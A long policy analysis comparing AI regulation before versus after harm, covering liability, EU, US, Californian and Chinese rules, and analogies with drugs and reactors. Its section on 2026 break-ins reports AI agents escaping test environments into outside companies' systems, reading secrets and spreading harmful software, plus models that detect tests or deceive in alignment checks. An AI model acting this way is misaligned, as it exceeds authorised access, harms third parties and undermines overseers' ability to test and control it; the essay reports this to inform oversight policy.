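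Since 1977, US federal law has required coal companies to post a bond before they dig, so that there is money to restore the land. Some states let large companies with strong finances guarantee the money themselves. When several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, more than $2 billion of the guarantees were their own promises. A bond from an AI developer would need to be cash or a guarantee from an independent bank, for the same reason that Trout would bar captive insurers.

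A bond also requires someone to define the unsafe act in advance, so it enforces an ex ante rule and is only as good as that rule. It would deter a developer from skipping a required test or running an agent in an unsealed environment, but it would do nothing about a model that passes every test and still causes a catastrophe.

### Where liability stops

The table shows how much of the harm an uninsured developer would pay for in three invented accidents if victims always won.

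| Accident | Developer with $50 billion | Start-up with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| A death after dangerous medical advice ($10 million) | 100% | 100% |
| An AI agent's attack on a chain of hospitals ($1 billion) | 100% | 5% |
| The failure of a national power grid ($500 billion) | 10% | 0.01% |

Liability can work well for deaths like those in the chatbot cases, because the victim's family can find the developer, has a record of what happened and is suing for a sum the developer can pay. Whether it can work for the attack on the hospitals depends on who made the agent. Small developers would need compulsory insurance, and a $1 billion policy seems more realistic than a $500 billion one, although even that would be twice the largest policy reactor owners can buy.

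Some harms are too spread out for private lawsuits, however rich the developer is. The states' complaints against OpenAI mention damage to users' critical thinking, which may be real but would be hard for any one person to prove or put a price on. Attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public, but they can pursue only a few cases.

For the power grid, even the richer developer would lose an amount equal to only a tenth of the harm, but the law can still threaten the people who run the company. The US Department of Energy does this with the contractors that run its nuclear facilities. The government pays for any damage they do, so the contractors owe the victims nothing. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and that directors and employees can face criminal charges for breaking them "knowingly and willfully". Managers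 who could go to prison have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on what their company owns. But a prosecutor has to show which safety rule they broke, so someone must already have written a rule that fits the technology.

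## Do AI rules keep pace with AI systems?

The threat of punishing managers works only if a rule that fits the technology already exists. Governments have been writing rules for AI since 2021, and the dates show how long the process takes. The effects of these rules are harder to determine because companies and regulators keep much of the evidence confidential.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose. Software that screened job applicants counted as high-risk and had to meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, while a spam filter faced almost no requirements. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because people used it for many purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for requirements on the models behind such chatbots, and the final law, which entered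 into force in August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

The duties in that chapter began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the developer must normally also test the model for severe risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers only a year later, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

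The main result so far is a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety. Companies that signed send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models. The public sees summaries at most, so outsiders cannot tell whether a report ever led a developer to change a model. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under this chapter.

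The high-risk rules were the core of the original proposal for the EU's AI Act, but they will apply last. The EU postponed most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The standards bodies were late, and without technical standards companies would have had to guess what the law required.

Italy's privacy regulator acted much faster under an older law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check.

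### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year after state senator Scott Wiener introduced it. He had introduced the bill a few months after the governor vetoed his stricter SB 1047, and he added the duties for frontier developers in July 2025. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

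Under SB 53, large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. The first public dispute over this requirement came in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by leaving out extra safety measures that its own framework required. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would trigger those measures. It admitted that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

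The dispute is about a promise that OpenAI itself wrote. A law that holds developers to their own frameworks stays up to date easily, because developers revise those frameworks as their models improve, but a developer that promises less is also less likely to break the law. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, equal to about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year.

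Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, so there is no public count of the reports from the law's first year.

### China and the White House

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect about four months later, on 15 August. A company must file with the regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Under national guidance issued in 2024, the company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

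Of the rules now in force, this system comes closest to pre-market approval for chatbots. It mainly checks for forbidden content (such as calls to overthrow the state), discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could meet the standard and still be very good at breaking into computers. The regulator lists the services it accepts but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot estimate how many harmless ones it blocks.

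Executive Order 14409, signed in the United States in June 2026, deals almost entirely with hacking. It directs officials to measure models' cyber abilities with secret tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to be "covered frontier models" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of worries about competitiveness, and the review period shrank from a proposed 90 days to 30.

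Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and an official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House had still not released it in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions this left open.

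Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, and publishing a list of hacking tasks might help criminals. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It suggests using existing government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they have secure facilities and take no money from developers.

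The government's two best-known interventions of the summer came before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

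The other intervention concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI said it first released as a limited preview at the government's request, telling officials which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the federal testing body, CAISI, evaluated the model before its public release on 9 July. The government had no approval law, yet within about four weeks it had delayed one release and shut down two other models. The shutdown took effect on the day Anthropic received the order, whereas the antitrust cases took six to nine years to produce a remedy. But there was no public standard that either company could have checked its models against beforehand.

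### Rule-making time measured in doublings

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks the growth of AI ability by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, it estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

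The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, 51 months after the Commission made its proposal in April 2021. At one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI models can handle would have doubled 2.9 times in the roughly 20 months before 2023. At one doubling every 4.3 months, it would have doubled another 7.2 times in the remaining 31 months. Ten doublings multiply the task length by about 1,000. METR's measurements of particular models give a similar answer. GPT-3, one of the strongest models at the time of the proposal, could handle tasks of about 9 seconds. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duties began, could handle tasks of a little over two hours, about 900 times as long.

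| Rule | First proposed | In effect | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 17 | 100,000-fold |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 5.1 | 35-fold |
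| China's rules for generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |
| US review framework | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |

Counting from the 2021 proposal is a little unfair to the EU's general-purpose duties, because that proposal did not deal with chatbots. Counting from ChatGPT's release gives 32 months, or 7.4 doublings, which is about 170-fold growth. The figure for high-risk systems is only a rough projection, because it assumes that the trend lasts until the end of 2027. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

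How much AI growth affects a rule depends on what the rule refers to. A program that ranks job applicants discriminates in much the same way whether or not the latest models can write code for a whole day, so the 100,000-fold growth probably does little harm to the EU's high-risk rules. SB 53 refers to each developer's own framework, and the sevenfold growth during its passage did not make it obsolete. But the EU's original categories failed when a product without a fixed purpose appeared, and thresholds based on computing power also become outdated quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model to pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. The Commission can raise this threshold through secondary legislation, which is much quicker than amending the Act.

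The quick rules came from officials who did not need a legislature. That also explains some of the rules' weaknesses, since a parliament would have been unlikely to pass a framework that nobody could read. Once a rule exists, checking one model takes far less time than writing the rule did. The longest task that models can handle grows by about 17% during a 30-day review and about 61% during a 90-day review. It would grow more than sixfold during a review as long as a typical drug's, at 11.7 months, so the model would be badly out of date by the time anyone could use it.

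### Break-ins during testing

Even a fast review helps only if it happens before the harm. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Readers can use the developers' own accounts to check whether the models were on the market at the time.

| Model | Whose test | When | On the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | OpenAI | July 2026 | No, and OpenAI did not plan to release it |
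| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | Yes, from 9 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic and a partner | January 2026 | No, still in development |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic and a partner | April 2026 or later | Apparently not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic and a partner | April 2026 or later | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Anthropic and a partner | April 2026 or later | No |

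OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to the internal research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 10 July, one day after Sol's public release, so Sol had already come through a federal evaluation, which is something close to approval. This does not prove that the evaluation was wrong, because OpenAI ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its customers' version has.

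Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. It also reports that Meta said its own models had hacked real systems in tests before release.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company started reviewing 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a model had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of one company's data. Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside machines within about an hour. A research model stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real.

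Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says all four incidents occurred during the cybersecurity tests it regularly runs before release. It does not give a date for each run of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so the table says "apparently".

Almost nobody noticed these break-ins when they happened. The two victims Anthropic reached in July did not know about them, though the earliest of those incidents dated from April. Without Anthropic's search, they would have had no reason to sue or complain. Spot checks would not have helped much either, since an inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six. The inspector would need to search the full set by machine, as Anthropic did, and even that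 search missed one incident the first time.

Investigation after the events also depended on the companies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis of only the events between 7 and 13 July. The first warning signs dated from May. Airlines and reactor owners cannot choose which part of an accident investigators examine. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, which is better but still voluntary.

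### Where a checkpoint would have to sit

A check at release would have come too late for most of these models and would never have applied to the two internal ones. Most existing rules have this limit. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and China's filing system covers only services offered to the public. The American review is timed by counting back from a planned release, so it does not cover a model with no planned release.

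SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of their models in their frameworks, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, that can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, was a critical incident.

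A broader definition of an incident might have given useful warning. If it had covered the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, California's 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, and OpenAI resumed its tests after repairing the affected service. A duty to report might have forced somebody to connect the two observations, though they might still not have understood them.

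Proposals such as the SAFE AI Act would put the check before a company's own staff use the model. But a reviewer needs to know what the model can do, which means testing it. Developers run such tests without the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so if approval required more of these tests, there would be more occasions for a break-in. Government testers have the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In another of the institute's tests, OpenAI says, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services without permission. The institute discovered this on 28 July, 19 days after the model went on sale, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

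The earliest useful rule would therefore cover the test itself. It could require a developer to confirm that the environment is sealed, watch the runs as they happen and stop them all if an agent gets out. Anthropic's failure was mainly of this kind, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew that the tests were connected to the internet. The rule would have to cover contractors like Irregular as well as developers.

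A rule that test machines must be isolated from the internet doesn't depend on an estimate of how dangerous the model is, so it goes out of date slowly. An inspector can check whether a machine can reach the internet without knowing whether the model on it is twice or ten times as capable as the last one. But OpenAI's machines were supposed to be isolated, and its agents found a way out that the company had not known about. For the strongest models, the rule also has to require monitoring in case the isolation fails.

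Release still matters for other harms. A criminal can misuse a model only after getting access to it, and the dangers of bad medical advice or emotional dependence grow with the number of users. A check before release suits these harms if a test can reveal them. It also suits publishing the weights, the one step that developers cannot undo.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The Commerce Department could shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a day because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. Any check on an open model has to come before publication and cover what people could do after removing the safeguards, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

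Many of the best open models come from outside the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the strongest open model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models. At METR's rate, three months is 0.7 doublings, so the open model would handle tasks about 60% as long as the closed ones could. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those behind its own incident.

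A three-month lead limits what an American pre-release review can achieve. If a regulator permanently refused to approve a dangerous American model and a foreign developer published an equivalent three months later, the refusal would have delayed the danger by three months. A 30-day review would use a third of the lead, and the 90 days first proposed for the American order would use all of it. The loss of lead may be smaller in practice, because some developers train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and delaying those models would slow the imitators too. General benchmark scores may also be a poor measure of the gap in a particular dangerous skill.

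Three months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and companies with early access repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. After 30 days, half would be left for attackers, and after 90 days an eighth. This is the reasoning behind giving trusted partners access first, as the American order suggests. It works better for software than for biology, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed with an update.

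Foreign developers might also accept a similar check. China already reviews chatbots offered to people in China, but its rules do not require developers to get approval before posting model weights for the rest of the world. A check that covered those models would need an agreement between governments or a rule for the websites and cloud companies that distribute them.

### Releases that developers held back

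Developers have also held models back without a law requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model, only to selected partners, although a public release would probably have been profitable. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported that Anthropic was investigating claims that outsiders had gained access within days through a contractor's system. The voluntary hold also let one company decide who would get a powerful tool first, and the partners it chose included Apple and Goldman Sachs.

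Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Giving up weeks of sales of a flagship model because of poor test results is better evidence of restraint than a published promise.

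Companies also reacted to the break-ins. OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training runs. Anthropic stopped all of its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble. The companies acted without a government order, and probably faster than a regulator would have, since they already had the evidence.

A voluntary hold depends on the developer's own tests. Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. Those tests had never included a task like the one that went wrong. An outside reviewer might have thought to include one, but the whole industry seems to have learned about the problem in the same few weeks. When Anthropic later simulated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

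Most examples of developers showing restraint also come from two companies. Suppose that five developers each build an equally dangerous model, and that each would independently hold it back 90% of the time. The chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A mandatory hold would cover the developer most tempted to release its model, if regulators could find that developer and make it obey. Even then, a developer in another country could publish a similar model a few months later.

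## How far the evidence carries over to advanced AI

Hardly any of the evidence on regulating before or after harm comes from frontier AI. Most of it comes from browsers, painkillers, airliners and reactors, so its value depends on how closely those cases resemble AI, especially in five respects. A late remedy still helps if people can reverse the harm, and approval can work if officials can measure the danger beforehand. Supervision is easier with a few firms than with thousands, and harder when the product keeps changing. Without a credible estimate of what would have happened without a rule, nobody can tell whether the rule prevented any harm.

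The table gives rough ratings on these points. Its last row describes the case that most of the argument is about.

| Record | Can people reverse the harm? | Can officials measure it beforehand? | How many firms? | How fast does the product change? | Is there a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Mostly, though failed rivals rarely return | Poorly; it takes a market forecast | Usually one per case | Fast, sometimes during the case | Weak |
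| Digital Markets Act | Mostly | Partly; officials can count users and traffic | Seven by April 2026 | Fast | Good for browsers, weak elsewhere |
| Drugs | Often not | Well for common effects, poorly for rare ones | Many, all known to the regulator | Not at all after approval | Good for single drugs, disputed for the approval law |
| AI medical devices | Sometimes | Well, for one narrow task | Many | With each update | Weak |
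| Aircraft | No | Mostly, if engineers foresee every failure | A few | Slowly | Weak |
| Reactors | No | Partly; accidents are too rare to check the forecast | Dozens at most | Very slowly | Weak; one comparison with Chernobyl |
| Liability | Money losses yes, deaths no | Courts measure it afterwards | Any number | Often faster than the lawsuit | Weak |
| AI laws | Some of it | Poorly for new dangers | A handful at the frontier | Every few months | Almost none |
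| Catastrophe from a frontier model | No | No agreed test | A handful, plus makers of open models | Every few months | None |

AI laws are closest to the last row because they cover the same companies and models, but they have produced few results that outsiders can check. The best estimates come from company trials that test single drugs against a control group, and from research on browser choice screens that compared Firefox's growth in the EU with its growth in 43 other countries. Advanced AI differs from drugs because it can change after approval, and from browser choice screens because it is more likely to cause deaths.

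Findings about how officials and companies behave probably carry over to AI better than findings about products. Drug approvals piled up just before the FDA's deadlines, and an AI agency with a 90-day limit would probably see the same pattern. The Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash, and an AI regulator might also hesitate to shut down something millions of people use. Drug trials are accurate because they give thousands of patients the same molecule and count a known kind of event, so their accuracy is no reason to expect an AI reviewer to be as accurate.

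### Lost competition and lost lives

Antitrust law and the Digital Markets Act provide the most detailed record of governments dealing with fast-moving technology firms. Frontier AI developers resemble those firms, and some, such as Google and Meta, are the same companies. Both groups consist of a few rich companies that know more than their regulators and change their products while cases are still going on.

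Advanced AI could cause harm that is much harder to repair than the harm in digital-market cases. Those cases are about lost competition, which money or new competitors can often make up for. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle their disputes, and ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp after six months. If a model helped someone release an engineered virus, an order six months later could not undo the deaths.

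These records are therefore useful mainly as evidence about speed and evasion. The large antitrust cases usually took six to nine years to produce a binding remedy, while the Commission's main case against Google under the Digital Markets Act took 28 months. Companies also found ways to obey a rule without achieving its purpose. Meta replaced its ban on rival assistants with a fee, and Apple's installation steps made most people give up on a rival app store. An AI developer that had to admit government evaluators could give them slow or incomplete access. But none of these cases shows whether a rule makes a catastrophe less likely, because none of the rules was meant to prevent one.

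Even the evidence on speed may not carry over. Antitrust cases often begin with a complaint from a rival that knows what happened to it. The two companies that Anthropic contacted in July about intrusions by its agents had not noticed them, so enforcement against AI developers could start later than these cases suggest. It could also move faster once it starts, because governments act quickly when they fear for national security. The Commerce Department's order in June took two Anthropic models offline in a day. That order did not have to meet a public standard or survive an appeal, and those requirements take up much of the time in antitrust cases.

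### Where drug-style approval fits badly

The evidence from medicine involves deaths, so the stakes are closer to those of advanced AI. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval would suit frontier models. They were sceptical, and events since have supported some of their reasons more than others.

An AI product is hard to define. The FDA approves a particular molecule, but people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and whether tests of one version apply to another. Federal testers had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but when it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, it had weaker safeguards than customers get. Whether the government had reviewed that product depends on whether the safeguards count as part of it.

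Another problem is that nobody can list the possible harms. In a working paper, Carpenter explains this with an insurance model in which the total loss depends on the number of events and the cost of each. If a drug damages 200 livers a year and each case costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is $200 million. For an AI catastrophe, nobody knows either number, and people may not even have thought of the event. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter, following Nassim Taleb, calls the Lucretius problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

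Carpenter's examples from January 2024 illustrate how hard it is to predict which AI incidents will happen. He asked when AI systems might take over transport or power grids, release biological weapons or seize military weapons. Two and a half years later, the incident that alarmed governments was a group of agents breaking into a company to steal the answers to a test. He meant his list only as simple examples, and one of those events may still happen. Carpenter and colleagues later divided possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. Writing scenarios moves events from the first group to the second, so a regulator that does it regularly should be surprised less often.

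Tests may also give wrong results for harms that people have anticipated. Carpenter and Ezell worried that training might teach a model to behave well during tests and differently in use. According to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. Drug regulators have never had to deal with this, because a tumour cannot detect that it is in a clinical trial.

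AI risks can also spread beyond the company that created them. Someone can steal a failed model and use it, whereas a failed drug goes unused. The unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in did harm without being stolen. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common rules across countries matter more for AI than for drugs, and the strength of China's open models supports that conclusion.

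One concern in 2024 was that cheaper training might let many small laboratories build frontier models, though rising costs might instead leave only a few companies. That concern looks weaker now, at least for the newest models, because costs have so far kept the number of developers small. The FRONTIER Act's supporters defend it partly because it covers only a handful of firms. But many more organisations modify, deploy and test models. An approval system aimed only at developers would miss the contractor that supplied Anthropic's faulty test environments.

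Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles, along with the lack of well-defined risks that testers can count. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish the studies it asks for. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 post-approval studies they had promised. Close oversight also takes a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the $100 million a year proposed for the federal AI testing body would pay for about 200 evaluators at $500,000 each. The banking system has far more firms to inspect, but each frontier developer would have far fewer people watching it than a large bank does.

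### Reasons to keep approval possible

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether. They thought the missing conditions might develop, as they had for drugs. A 1906 law let the American government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not review them before sale. Congress required that review in 1938 and proof that a drug works in 1962. By then, according to Carpenter, the FDA had developed many of the methods for judging such proof while working under the lighter rules.

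The pace of AI development is a problem for this comparison. The drug laws took 56 years to move from inspection to proof. A developer that produces a new generation of models every six months would go through 112 generations in that time. Carpenter and Ezell also accept that the worst risks might occur while governments are still learning, and that society might not recover. The poisonings that led to the 1938 law were terrible, but the country could still act on the lesson.

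Lighter AI rules have at least begun to spread. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models, with duties concerning transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. This is the kind of experiment that Carpenter and Ezell had in mind. Outsiders have learned little from it so far, because California will not publish summaries of the incident reports until 2027. It may also end early, because Stan reports that the Senate draft giving the federal government the power to block models would override state AI laws.

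Carpenter expects AI rules to be easier to undo than drug rules, because hospitals, insurers and professions have not yet built their work around them. Governments could then try approval without committing to it forever. He seems to be right that AI rules are easy to undo. The Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, and the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules before they applied. But easy reversal may make it harder to learn whether rules work, because a rule dropped before it takes effect provides no evidence of its effects.

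Better tests could help more. Drug regulators often accept surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a shrinking tumour that stand in for longer life. Carpenter suggested that AI regulators might use similar signs, such as how easily a model's safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic's simulation of part of one of its own incidents is a test of this kind, since a regulator could count how often a model takes a harmful action and set a limit.

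The company designed that simulation only after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Surrogates can also mislead. The drug torcetrapib raised patients' "good" cholesterol but increased their risk of death, and a model might behave more safely in a simulated break-in while becoming more dangerous in situations nobody had simulated.

### How much proof to ask for

If the evidence is this thin, governments need to decide how much is enough before they act. American researchers debated this during the fight over California's SB 1047. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted research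 on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, and a plan linking particular findings to particular responses.

The news site Transformer observed at the time that calls for evidence-based AI policy implied that SB 1047 was not based on evidence, and that many of their supporters doubted AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can keep that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also hard to measure. Researchers can more easily detect that a model insults an ethnic group than that it subtly associates the group with worse jobs.

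Casper and colleagues compare the calls for evidence with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, which delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. They also report that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had business ties that it did not disclose. The statement's website later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Readers had good reason to want those details, but the ties do not show that the argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because smokers were already dying when the companies asked for more research, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe.

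In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may do (such as a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which govern how the company does it (such as a nutrition label requirement). They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting how to shut a system down. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

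The remaining disagreement is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests, and is mainly about the power to block a model. Bommasani and colleagues also supported reports of harm after release and a possible registry of capable models. By the summer of 2025, much of the same group was recommending testing before release, mandatory disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise treats weak evidence as a reason for independent assessments and incident reports, though it notes that not every imaginable risk deserves resources.

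For that power, the amount of proof required should depend on what a mistake would cost. At the earlier figures of $25 billion for a 90-day delay and $5 trillion for a catastrophe, a delay that would prevent the catastrophe is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A government that waited until it was 95% sure would be acting as though the catastrophe would cost only about $26 billion. A permanent ban would cost far more than a 90-day delay, so it would need stronger evidence.

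The weak point in this calculation is the probability. Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 statement, and Sayash Kapoor have written that estimating the risk from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are no past data. If they are right, nobody can say whether the chance is above or below 0.5%, and an official cannot use the calculation to decide whether to release the model or hold it back. Carpenter and Ezell warn that an imagined catastrophe cannot by itself justify the strictest rule, because anyone can imagine the end of the world.

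The case for process rules depends much less on how likely the danger is, because the rules cost little even if the danger turns out to be small. Opponents worry that the information these rules produce will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. That answer is too optimistic given recent American policy, in which a voluntary review turned into something like approval while its tests and thresholds remained secret.

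Compulsory records could also help people who sue. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that claims about AI and other automated systems often fail before trial. Plaintiffs need evidence to get a judge to order disclosure, but that evidence is in the documents they want disclosed. The families suing over chatbots are better off because they often have records of the conversations. Without a duty to document risks, there may also be nothing to disclose, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court.

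The speed of AI progress makes all of this harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem as the "evidence dilemma". Its editors had already begun publishing updates between the yearly editions, as they announced in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. If a standard of proof takes three years to meet, governments could end up regulating only models that nobody uses any more.

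### Disasters that did not happen

The records also omit much of what a fair comparison would need. The months a product waited for approval are easy to count, but a prevented disaster leaves no victims or investigation. This is selection bias, because the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones.

Suppose an AI agency reviews one major model a year, and each review costs the economy $25 billion in delay. The reviews cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, which reduces expected losses by $50 billion a year. Over ten years the agency would cost $250 billion and reduce expected losses by about $500 billion. But the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% with the agency and 82% without it, so that is the most likely outcome either way. Critics could then point to the $250 billion cost, and the agency could not identify any disaster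 it had prevented.

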